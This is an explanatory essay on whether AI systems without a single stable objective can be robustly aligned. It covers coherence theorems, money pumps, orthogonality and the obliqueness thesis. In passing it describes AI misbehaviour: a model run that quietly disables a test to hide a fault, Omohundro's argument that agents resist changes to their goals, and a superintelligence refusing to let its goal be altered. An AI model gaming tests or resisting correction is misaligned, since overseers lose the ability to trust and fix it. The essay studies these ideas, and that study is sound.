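# Can AI Be Robustly Aligned If It Has No Single, Stable Objective?

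## What it means to align a system that may have no single objective

AI alignment research aims to make artificial systems act as the people who build and use them intend. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask how people can create agents that behave in accordance with a user's intentions. Much writing on the subject also assumes that a system's behaviour comes from an objective, that this objective is stable over time, and that it is separate from the system's skills. On these assumptions, alignment means finding the objective and making sure it is the right one.

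The large neural networks behind current AI systems may not have a single, stable objective. Nobody writes an objective into them by hand. Training shapes whatever values they have and stores them in the same numbers as their knowledge and skills. Their behaviour can vary with the wording of a request, from one run to the next, and over time. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can reliably align such a system, and even about what aligning it would mean.

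### Policy, objective and utility function

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot's *policy* is the rule, often probabilistic, that determines its next action from what it has observed. In the simplest version, the policy is a list of three digits, with 1 for a room the robot cleans and 0 for a room it leaves, so (1, 0, 1) means it cleans the attic and the kitchen. A fuller policy would also depend on which doors are shut, how much charge the battery holds and what happened yesterday. Leike and colleagues define a policy in this fuller way, as a mapping from the whole history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action.

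An *objective* is a ranking or scoring of outcomes, such as "kitchen before bedroom before attic", that a system's behaviour tends to promote. It is comparative, like preference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, where preferring one option means taking it as more desirable than another.

A *utility function* is an objective written as numbers, so that the system prefers whatever has the higher expected number. Skalse and colleagues give the attic 1 point, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 3, and a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen earns 4. The numbers do more than the ranking once outcomes are uncertain. To find the expected utility of an act, in the standard definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and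 adds up the results:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Suppose the robot has enough battery charge to visit only one room, and someone sometimes locks the kitchen. The bedroom is always worth 2, and the kitchen is worth 3 if it is open. If the robot estimates that the kitchen is open half the time, going there has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses the bedroom. If it estimates that the kitchen is open nine days in ten, the expected value is 2.7, so it chooses the kitchen. The robot's policy changes because its estimate changes, even though its utility function stays the same.

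### The two assumptions in dispute

The robot in that calculation keeps its values separate from its abilities. An engineer could change the three numbers without touching the part that estimates doors, or install a better estimator without changing the numbers. The first of the two disputed assumptions is that AI systems in general have this separation.

Leike and colleagues built a research programme on such a division, separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A reward model learns the "what" from a user's feedback, and an agent learns the "how" by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. They argue that people who understand the reward function know what the agent is optimising for, and can plug in a more capable agent as methods improve. But the division is between two programs used in training, and the trained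 agent is a single network. Leike and colleagues also warn of a "reward-result gap": the reward function that would best explain the trained agent's behaviour may differ from the one its trainers supplied, for example because the agent explored too little or training stalled. Separating the "what" from the "how" during training therefore does not guarantee that they are separate in the trained agent.

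The second assumption is that the values form one stable objective. Bostrom (2012) makes this an explicit condition in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that if designers can engineer an agent's goal system so that it stably pursues a goal they chose, one can predict that the agent will pursue that goal, and more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. He leaves open whether designers can do this. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, objects to the idea that an AI system has a single "layer" of goals. In Grietzer's view, the systems likely to matter soon are composites, and their effects depend on how a language model interacts with its feedback training, its prompts and plug-ins, its interface and the habits of its users.

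The two assumptions can fail separately. A robot that uses one table of points on weekdays and another on Sundays has two sets of values, though an engineer can find and edit both. Another system might consistently pursue one goal without having a separate part that stores only that goal.

### What the orthogonality thesis does and does not settle

The best-known argument that intelligence and goals are separate is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He sees no reason why a very intelligent machine could not devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He does allow that a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated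 motives, and that a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is the claim that for any tractable goal, such as making paperclips, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or complicated in any way that the goal does not require. Yudkowsky supports the strong form with a thought experiment. If rich aliens offered people an enormous reward for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips could do at least as well. The thesis excludes goals that nobody could plan for, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once.

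The orthogonality thesis is a good answer to anyone who expects a sufficiently clever machine to become kind on its own. But it is a weak guide to how trained networks are organised, and its two main proponents both qualify it. Yudkowsky writes that it concerns at least one possible agent and does not hold for every architecture or every way of building agents. He mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical design. Its designers can only make it care about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and making it care about diamonds in the outside world would not be easy. Bostrom notes that even when a combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, giving a superintelligent agent that goal is not necessarily easy in practice.

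Training starts from one network and adjusts it in small steps, so a developer can reach only some of the possible minds. The networks within reach may use the same internal machinery for valuing and for understanding, even if some design that nobody has built keeps the two separate. Yudkowsky, cautioning that he may be misquoting, reports a related worry from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that perhaps only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems with limited computing power. For instance, internal retraining might adequately supervise only goals that are direct functions of sense data. Human-friendly goals may not be among the stable ones. But a trained network whose values and knowledge could not be separated would not refute the weak form of the thesis, which concerns only what minds are possible.

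### How a language model is made, and why it varies

The systems at issue are mostly large language models. These are neural networks, which consist of a great many simple calculations whose results depend on numbers called weights. A model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

In *pre-training*, developers run the network over a very large collection of text and gradually adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually follows. The text comes from people with many different aims and temperaments, so predicting it well requires predicting all of them. In *post-training*, developers narrow the network's behaviour by training it further on examples of good answers, on ratings by people or other models, and on tasks with results that a program can check, such as whether code passes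 its tests. All these stages adjust the weights of the same network, and none of them writes an explicit objective into it.

A program produces text by *sampling*. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back into the model and repeats. The weights stay fixed throughout, but the probabilities depend on the preceding text, so two prompts can produce quite different behaviour from the same weights.

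Two runs on the same prompt can also diverge. Suppose an answer contains twenty points where the model could take one of two options, and the likelier option has a probability of 95% each time. A run takes the likelier option at all twenty points with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Most runs therefore take the less likely option at least once, and every later token then depends on that choice. Runs have far more chances to diverge in a long task, which involves many thousands of tokens and results returned by tools.

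### Why every policy maximises something

Variation of this kind does not by itself show that a language model has no single objective, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, one such function gives a complete history of observations and actions a score of 1 if every action in it is one the policy would take at that point, and 0 otherwise. The policy always scores 1, the maximum, so it maximises expected utility.

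Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a version that awards a point for each step at which the action matches the policy. Scoring the whole history is slightly safer, because a system that earns a point per step might gain by making one wrong move that let it take many more steps. Leike and colleagues had used a related construction as grounds for hope, arguing that if any histories count as aligned behaviour, some reward function makes an optimal agent produce only those. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the general point with a creature that only twitches, which perfectly maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches.

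The recipe still works for a policy that acts at random, but the resulting utility function omits the probabilities of its actions, which are a large part of a language model's behaviour. Suppose we count an action as one the policy would take if its probability is above zero. The random policy then scores 1, but so does a policy that always picks the same one of those actions.

The trick depends on being free to score entire histories. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that scores that depend only on the present situation, and not on the path that led to it, can capture many tasks but not all. Some sets of acceptable behaviours and some rankings of behaviours fit no such score. The cleaning robot gives a small example of how restricting the score can rule out a preference. Suppose each room is worth a fixed number of points and the points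 add up. The owner finds cleaning all three rooms and cleaning none equally acceptable, and anything in between worse. No assignment of points fits this preference. Cleaning none scores 0, so the three rooms must also add up to 0. Then either every room is worth 0 and all policies tie, or some room is worth more than 0 and cleaning only that room beats both policies the owner accepts.

Saying that a system has an objective is empty unless we limit what counts as one. A useful limit is that the objective must be simpler than the behaviour it explains and must predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen. The robot can meet this test. Each of three doors may be open or shut, and the battery may hold charge for zero, one, two or three rooms, which makes 8 × 4 = 32 situations. A full description of the policy needs 32 entries, but the rule "kitchen before bedroom before attic, as far as the charge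 allows" fills in all of them. An observer who had watched the robot only on days with charge for one room could also use the rule to predict what it would do with charge for two. The all-purpose utility function is built by copying in the 32 entries, so nobody can write it down before seeing them.

Having an objective is therefore a matter of degree. A short objective that matched 30 of the 32 entries would still be worth knowing, although the other two might be the ones that matter.

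### Four ways of lacking a single objective

A system's disunity can appear between runs, between contexts, over time, and between its internal parts.

The same model with the same prompt does different things on different runs. Often this is harmless: two runs may repair a faulty program by different methods, and both may serve the person who asked. The variation counts as disunity of objective when the runs promote different outcomes, for example when one repairs the program and another quietly disables the test that would have exposed the fault.

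The same caution applies even more to differences between contexts, because a system with a stable objective should behave differently in different circumstances. A robot that goes to the bedroom because someone has locked the kitchen has not changed its values. But if it cleaned the kitchen first on weekdays and the attic first on Sundays, with the same doors open and the same battery level, that would suggest it has no single objective. One could still describe it as having one by adding "except on Sundays", but each such exception brings the objective closer to a copy of the table of behaviour.

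A system's objectives may change during one long task, as the history that the model conditions on grows, or between versions, as developers train the weights further. An agent might also change its final goals deliberately. Bostrom lists several possible reasons, including to become a more trustworthy partner in a bargain and to save the storage space taken up by a part of its utility function that it will hardly ever use.

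Disunity between internal parts is the hardest to see from outside. Different components of a network may push towards different outcomes, and the network's behaviour is then their combined effect. In the composites that Grietzer describes, some of the components lie outside the network. The behaviour can still be steady, because opposed parts can balance in the same way every time.

In practice, a system can have one of these conditions without the others. Making a model always choose its most probable token removes nearly all the variation between runs but doesn't change the variation between contexts. So a finding about one kind of disunity is poor evidence about the others.

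### What robust alignment demands

An influential definition of robust alignment assumes that a system has an objective. It comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which concerns learned systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Such a system is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the one its trainers used across all the conditions it may meet, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on past training data. The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The agent may have learned to go to doors or to red objects, and either would produce the same behaviour in training. Because the definition compares two objectives, it doesn't apply to a system that lacks one. Leike and colleagues, by contrast, count as a solution any policy that produces behaviour in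 accordance with the user's intentions, a standard that applies whatever the system's internal structure.

By the behavioural standard, alignment is robust if it holds in new situations, under pressure, and as the system grows more capable. Holding in new situations is a separate requirement, as the red doors example illustrates, because a machine learning model is typically dependable only on inputs that resemble its training data.

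Pressure includes people's attempts to craft inputs that make a system misbehave, and the system's incentive to exploit any loophole that increases its reward. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which an agent trained against a fixed reward model. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while the agent's true game score collapsed.

They consider an alignment method only a stopgap if it stops working on stronger systems. They expect a more capable agent to be more likely to produce surprising behaviour nobody intended, but also better at avoiding unsafe states.

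Developers cannot test a system in every situation it will meet. If it had one simple objective and they knew what it was, they could infer how the system would behave in untested situations from how it behaved in tested ones. If it has no such objective, they need another basis for that inference, or a reason to think that a single objective will emerge.

Four views give different accounts of how to align a system that may have no single objective. Some people think disunity is a passing stage, because a capable agent comes under pressure to avoid money pumps, which are series of acceptable trades that leave it with less than it began with. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that consistent preferences keep an agent from making such a losing series of trades. Those who hold the obliqueness thesis think an agent can't be divided into values that are free to vary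 and beliefs fixed by its intelligence. They expect a system's values to shift as its understanding grows, so that nobody can set them once and leave them. Others think a system can be safe and useful with many contextual values, which are learned influences on decisions that are active only in some situations. Some researchers look for unity in a persona, a character that the language model can simulate, and aim to align "the Assistant", the character that users normally meet.

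## The view that capable agents become coherent

People who expect capable agents to become coherent, meaning that their choices come to fit one consistent objective, mostly don't claim that present models are coherent. They think inconsistency makes an agent do worse by its own standards, and that an agent capable enough to notice this will correct it. On this view, if a model has no single objective, that condition is temporary.

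### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts all three offers. It now has A again but is 3 dollars poorer, and the trader can start over.

According to Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a money-pump argument must show that an agent who breaks an alleged rule of rationality, but is otherwise rational, would in some possible situation pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Without the requirement that the agent know its choices in advance, the argument would prove little, since anyone can lose money through surprise.

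An agent with circular preferences can lose money even when no trader sets out to exploit it. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. That person will spend a lot of money on taxis between the three cities.

Yudkowsky's essay for Arbital extends the idea to quantities. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than if she had not traded. Yudkowsky calls her strategy *dominated*, because another available strategy does strictly better, whatever an apple is worth relative to an orange. He argues that if no set of relative values is consistent with all of someone's trades, some rearrangement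 of the trades would have left that person with more.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he buys a $1,000,000 liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more lives with the same money. To avoid such waste, he must behave, at least roughly, as if he put a single price on a life. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the argument concerns the administrator's behaviour and does not prove that he has a price in mind. So even if the money-pump argument succeeds completely, it leaves open whether a network stores its objective anywhere an engineer could find it.

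### From consistent choices to expected utility

The standard mathematical result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are gambles with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- *Transitivity*: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
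- *Independence*: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a gamble on X or Z to a gamble on Y or Z with the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U for which

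$$X \succsim Y \iff \mathbb{E}[U(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[U(Y)],$$

where the left side means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. The cleaning robot shows what the numbers express. It gives 2 points to the bedroom and 3 to the kitchen, so it is indifferent between a certain bedroom and a kitchen that is open with probability 2/3. An observer who found that point of indifference could recover the ratio of the two values. Doubling all the points, or adding a million to every outcome, would change none of the robot's choices.

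Yudkowsky's essay uses dominated strategies to argue for expected utility, and the axioms are a convenient way to check what such arguments have to establish. He admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he adds that observers much less intelligent than a machine won't be able to see its remaining mistakes, so it may make sense for them to treat it as coherent.

### Why an agent might guard and tidy its goals

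In 2008 Omohundro argued that an agent with goals has reason to protect them. Suppose the cleaning robot has enough charge for one room a day, every door is open, and its owner proposes to raise the attic from 1 point to 10. If the robot keeps its present table, it will clean the kitchen for the next hundred days and earn 300 points. If it accepts the change, it will clean the attic every day instead. Those hundred clean attics would be worth 1,000 points under the new table, but the robot makes the decision using its present table, under which they are worth only 100. It therefore resists the change, even without any special instinct for self-preservation.

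Omohundro also expected agents to make their goals consistent, since inconsistent preferences waste resources. Suppose a robot has two tables of points, one that rewards an empty kitchen on weekdays and one that rewards an empty attic on Sundays. It will carry the same boxes upstairs and down again every week. It could score better on the weekday table by locking the attic on Saturday night so that the boxes stay there, and better on the Sunday table by countering this on Sunday. It would do better on both if it left the boxes in the shed. Whether one table ends up disabled or the robot settles on a compromise between them, it ends up with something closer to a single objective.

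The two halves of Omohundro's argument are hard to combine in a disunited system. An agent protects its goals by using its current goals to judge any proposed change, but the two-table robot has no single answer to which goals it should protect. Bostrom's exceptions, such as changing one's goals to become a more trustworthy partner in a bargain, also apply, because a settlement between two sets of values is itself a change of goals. So the argument predicts that the system will become more unified more clearly than it predicts which goals will survive.

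### Why long tasks seem to need a steady end

Another reason to expect coherence is that difficult work takes a long time. Suppose a project takes 500 steps, and at each step an agent has a 1% chance of switching permanently to another goal. The chance that it still has its original goal after the last step is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. An agent can do much better if it notices when it has strayed and returns to the task. But to notice, it needs some lasting record of what it was trying to do.

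A capable agent must also cope with obstacles nobody foresaw. If the supplier has no more parts, the agent finds another supplier or redesigns the machine. When an agent reaches the same result from many starting points and by different routes, that result becomes the shortest description of its behaviour and the best guide to what it will do next. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly thinks that if an AI can find actions that force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, it will usually be reasonable to describe it as pursuing an objective, even if its internal workings are messy.

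I find no flaw in this as far as it goes.

The argument doesn't depend on a theorem, and models now finish much longer tasks than they did a few years ago. But it supports only the conclusion that a model keeps a goal for as long as the task lasts. That goal can be stored in the user's typed instruction, which the model rereads, and the same model may pursue a different goal for the next user. Such a system would be stable within each task without having an objective that spans tasks.

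### Coherence without a goal

If it works, the money pump argument would support a stronger conclusion than that, because it would apply to all of an agent's preferences at once. Shah objects that coherence alone doesn't make an agent goal-directed, since every behaviour fits some utility function. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals.

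The objection also applies to the trades. AI Impacts compares the money pump with an ordinary trip. A traveller pays an airline to take her away and pays again to come home, so she ends where she started with less money. She doesn't mind, because she wanted the trip. The agent that traded from A to C to B and back to A may also have wanted to go round. The trades are a loss only if the agent cares about what it holds at the end and not about how it got there.

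Defenders of the coherence view reply that training supplies this missing premise. Reinforcement learning that rewards results gives little reward to behaviour that goes in circles, so a network that valued circling would tend to lose that preference. This is a good reply, but it depends on how developers train systems, and it is only partly true. Developers also reward how a language model acts, such as whether it refuses certain requests, and a model could learn to care about that for its own sake.

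In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Shah writes that coherence theorems aren't enough on their own to make the case for AI risk. One must also argue that the AI will be goal-directed, and he thinks there are plausible arguments for that which don't rest on coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly limits the arguments to creatures whose own choices might thwart their preferences.

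### Thornley's case with three options

Thornley disputes an earlier step in the usual argument, the claim that theorems show that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he reviews the theorems cited for this claim and finds that none of them states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

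Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. An agent that has no strict preference between two things may be indifferent between them, or it may have what he calls a *preferential gap*. We can tell which by slightly improving one of them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

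Let A be the egg with the dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent strictly prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of the others. If we treat a gap as a tie, no utility function fits these preferences. B would have the same utility as both A and A−, so A and A− would have the same utility as each other, although the agent prefers A.

Now the agent faces two choices, and knows about both in advance. It can take A or move on, and if it moves on, it can take B or A−. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, it may move on, and since it doesn't prefer B to A−, it may then take A−. It would then have followed a dominated strategy, because it could have had A.

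But its preferences did not require it to do this. Thornley proposes a rule that an agent that has turned down an option will not later choose anything it ranks strictly below that option. The agent has turned down A, so it rules out A− and takes the album. It loses nothing by its own standards and still has its gap.

The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what choices are coming, and it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Such an agent turns down A only if some later option is not worse than A, so the rule always permits at least one option. Suppose the rule excludes an option X because X is worse than A, and the agent has to take Y instead. If Y were worse than X, then by transitivity it would also be worse than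 A, and the rule would have excluded it too.

If this is right, it also undermines Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms, transitivity, independence and continuity, because they all assume completeness. Thornley finds the same reliance on completeness in Omohundro's argument that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility.

Shah answers with a small theorem. Let $P(w_i, w_j)$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from world $w_i$ to world $w_j$. Someone can pump the agent if a sequence of moves brings it back to where it began and the payments add up to more than zero. If nobody can pump the agent, and it would pay to go from $w_1$ to $w_2$ and from $w_2$ to $w_3$, then it must demand payment to go from $w_3$ back to $w_1$, since otherwise the round trip would be a pump. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it only rules out cycles and doesn't establish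 completeness. Shah himself notes that he assumed completeness by giving every pair of worlds a price. By the end they largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether earlier writers had made an error or had just left an assumption unstated.

Gustafsson's more fundamental objection is that, at the second choice, the agent has no reason to care that it could once have had A. A is no longer available, and neither B nor the rest of the agent's future makes A− a bad choice. He argues in his book that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley replies that he is predicting what advanced artificial agents will do, not saying what rationality requires, and that an agent may well use its memory of past choices if doing so keeps it from losing. Gustafsson sees no reason why his principle should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.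 Still, this exchange clearly weakens the coherence argument as a prediction, because its defenders must now explain why an agent would close the gaps in its preferences when a simple rule about the past protects it equally well.

### Contracts between the parts

John Wentworth and David Lorell offer such an explanation in *Why Not Subagents?*. Wentworth had once argued that a system could have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, using financial markets as an example. Soares persuaded him otherwise and wrote up their exchange in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

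Wentworth and Lorell treat a system with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John gives mushroom 2 points, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. David gives mushroom 1 point, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most, so one of them would veto any swap involving anchovy. The committee therefore has the same pattern of preferences as Thornley's agent, with pepperoni as A, mushroom as A− and anchovy as B.

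Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of offer comes more often than the other, they use a lottery to balance them. Suppose that in 100 evenings the last offer would be anchovy for their mushroom pizza on 20, and pepperoni for their anchovy pizza on 40. John always waives his veto, and David waives his with probability 1/2. On average, 20 evenings move from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni:

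| | Evenings gained or lost | Change in John's points | Change in David's points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mushroom | −20 | −40 | −20 |
| Anchovy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | +20 | +60 | +40 |
| Total | 0 | +20 | +20 |

Both gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any system with gaps of this kind in its preferences can improve its prospects by making such a commitment, and that the process stops only when its preferences fit a utility function. Their argument is a problem for proposals like Thornley's, which would use incomplete preferences to make an AI easier to shut down.

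Wentworth and Lorell describe the argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous, and list several weaknesses. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they expect different offers, there may be no lottery that both accept, although they might then bet with each other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the odd mix of foresight and short-sightedness makes sense if something else, such as a designer or the training process, adjusts the preferences in advance. That version seems the most relevant to a neural network, because its parts have no obvious way to sign a contract.

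Critics point out that the result depends on the veto. An agent that follows Thornley's rule can swap across a gap, so it can trade mushroom for anchovy when anchovy might lead to pepperoni. They ask for a case in which the agent itself, rather than the negotiators imagined inside it, strictly prefers the commitment. Bargaining can also fail when it uses up resources or when the parties hide information from each other. Wentworth and Lorell have therefore identified a pressure on systems that work like committees, but they haven't shown that every agent with gaps works this way.

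### Whether an AI would meet the pump

Even a valid money pump affects an agent only if the agent encounters something like it. In the discussion of Thornley's essay, one commenter asks who is going to pump a superintelligence. Many of the proposed trade sequences seem contrived and unlikely to occur without an adversary. Financial markets might put some pressure on an agent to become coherent, but it could learn to be careful there without reorganising all its preferences. An agent that makes its preferences unexploitable also gives up some of them.

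Another commenter imagines an agent that would have to think a hundred times as long to fill in some of its missing preferences between options. If it filled them in arbitrarily to save effort, it might create a cycle in its preferences, and would then be vulnerable to a money pump. A system with limited computing power can therefore be safer if it leaves some comparisons unmade.

The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the full argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and will therefore act as if it maximised expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails, but thinks the way it fails offers lessons about how to model advanced systems.

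Those who worry about coherent AI can make a weaker claim. One participant in the discussion of Thornley's essay says the standard prediction is that an AI will be coherent *enough* in practice that people can't count on its inconsistencies when they need to shut it down. Most of the objections above don't apply to that claim. An agent could have human biases, violate the axioms in rare or trivial cases, and pursue a thousand goals instead of one, and still be very effective at getting things that people don't want. But the weaker claim doesn't follow from a theorem, so its proponents have to support it with evidence about particular systems.

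### Why a capable AI should have a fixed goal at all

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has asked why anyone should expect a capable AI to have a fixed goal. An agent may be very good at achieving its current goals without having a constant higher goal that directs them. People, for example, accomplish a great deal even though their aims change over their lifetimes.

One answer is that if developers select for results on long tasks during training, they also select for whatever produces those results, and steadily pursuing a goal is an efficient way to produce them. Another is that parts of an agent that undo each other's work, as in the case of the robot with two tables, have an incentive to defeat each other or to merge. Omohundro also argues that once an agent has settled on a goal, it has a reason to keep it.

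These answers make unity more likely but don't determine what form it takes. Suppose an AI wants to make water and discovers that water can contain ordinary hydrogen or its heavier form, deuterium. It might waste effort converting one kind to the other and back, over and over. It might decide that it only ever wanted heavy water. Or it might settle on nine parts heavy to one part light. The case for coherence counts against only the first outcome. An agent might also stay unsure what its goal meant and avoid irreversible steps until it learned more.

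A fixed goal also doesn't have to concern the whole world. A chess program that considers only legal moves plays far better than any human, and it doesn't try to take over the computer it runs on. Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer agents that respect limits on how they act, because customers don't want an assistant that breaks the law to finish an errand. It is uncertain how long such limits would last in an agent that could revise itself. The agent might treat them as part of what it values, or as obstacles to something it values more.

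### What good behaviour would then show

Soares expects the first minds that people build to be, by default, a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate goal that the rest of the system serves. He has long said that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, and that choosing the target is the smaller part. Some readers took this to mean that any practical AI will be cleanly organised around a single objective, which developers must replace with their own, but Soares says he did not mean that.

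He thinks that what such a mind ends up doing depends on the details of how it reflects and resolves its own tensions. He also believes that by the time an AI is fully superintelligent, it will have removed many of its inconsistencies and will behave as though it had a particular goal. It may even have something like a goal slot by then, but it will not let anyone change it. He therefore has little interest in training that might make an AI care a bit about diamonds in some contexts, since the problem he set was to build one that stably pursues diamonds.

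If Soares is right, good behaviour in a disunited system is weak evidence about what the system will pursue later. An owner who watches the two-table robot from Monday to Saturday sees it keep the kitchen clear, but she can't tell from this whether its weekday values will lead it to lock the attic, its Sunday values will prevail, or it will settle on the shed as a compromise. She would learn more by watching the robot when both sets of values apply at once.

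A clean test record might add little evidence that a system will settle on acceptable goals. As a rough illustration, suppose an observer thinks the odds of this are even. She gives a system that will settle on acceptable goals a 99% chance of behaving well throughout a year of testing. She gives one that won't a 95% chance, because the influences that will later prevail give it no reason to misbehave yet. After a perfect year, her confidence should rise from 50% to about 51%. The record would still be good evidence of how the system behaves now. And if the system never reconciles its conflicts, because a rule like Thornley's lets it leave them unresolved, its present behaviour would be a much better guide to its future behaviour.

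## The view that values cannot be separated from understanding

The case for coherence treats goals as something an agent can make consistent and then protect from change. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at MIRI, doubts that a mind can separate its goals from its understanding in this way. In 2024 she proposed the *obliqueness thesis*, which holds that some of what guides an agent changes as the agent thinks more, but does not end up the same in every agent. It is therefore neither a value that can vary independently of intelligence nor a belief that intelligence determines.

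Suppose a thousand agents with different goals all become much more intelligent. Strong orthogonality gives no reason to expect the extra intelligence to change their goals, whereas the goals should converge if what Taylor calls *diagonality* is true. Taylor expects the goals to change, often in similar directions, but still to differ at the end. She roughly guesses that values lie 3 degrees from full convergence, on a scale where 90 degrees would mean independence from intelligence. One commenter prefers 60 degrees. Taylor admits that it is unclear what such a number measures.

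Her model of an oblique quantity comes from *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The algorithm's probability for such a statement can end up being almost any number, and in that respect it resembles a freely chosen value. But the probability still changes as the market makes it consistent with the probabilities of related statements, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. So nobody can identify a part of the algorithm that reflection won't change. A designer could store a table of points outside the market, but the agent would still need the market to judge what the table implies.

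### Choices do not fix beliefs and values separately

Suppose two cleaning robots must each choose a plan in the morning, before finding out whether the owner will be at home. The first robot gives home and away a probability of 1/2 each, and values a clean room twice as much when she is at home. The second gives them 2/3 and 1/3, and values a clean room equally in both cases. If a plan leaves *x* rooms clean when she is at home and *y* when she is away, the two robots score it as follows:

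$$EU_1 = \tfrac12 \cdot 2x + \tfrac12 \cdot y = x + \tfrac12 y$$

$$EU_2 = \tfrac23 x + \tfrac13 y = \tfrac23\left(x + \tfrac12 y\right)$$

The second score is always two thirds of the first, so the robots rank all plans in the same order. They still do so after getting evidence about a particular day. Suppose a sensor lights up on 80% of the days when the owner is at home and 20% of the days when she is away. When it lights up, the first robot puts the odds that she is at home at 4 to 1, and its objective counts rooms cleaned for an owner at home double. The second robot puts the odds at 8 to 1 and counts all rooms equally. Both therefore give rooms cleaned for an owner at home eight times the weight of rooms cleaned while she is away.

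The trick works for any feature of the world. One can multiply the probability of every situation with that feature by some number, and divide the utility there by the same number, without changing any of the agent's choices. Taylor points out that one could even give all agents the same utility function and put every difference between them into their beliefs about what produces utility. Hardly anyone thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence, and she argues that if one can redescribe values as beliefs, values are unlikely to be independent of intelligence either.

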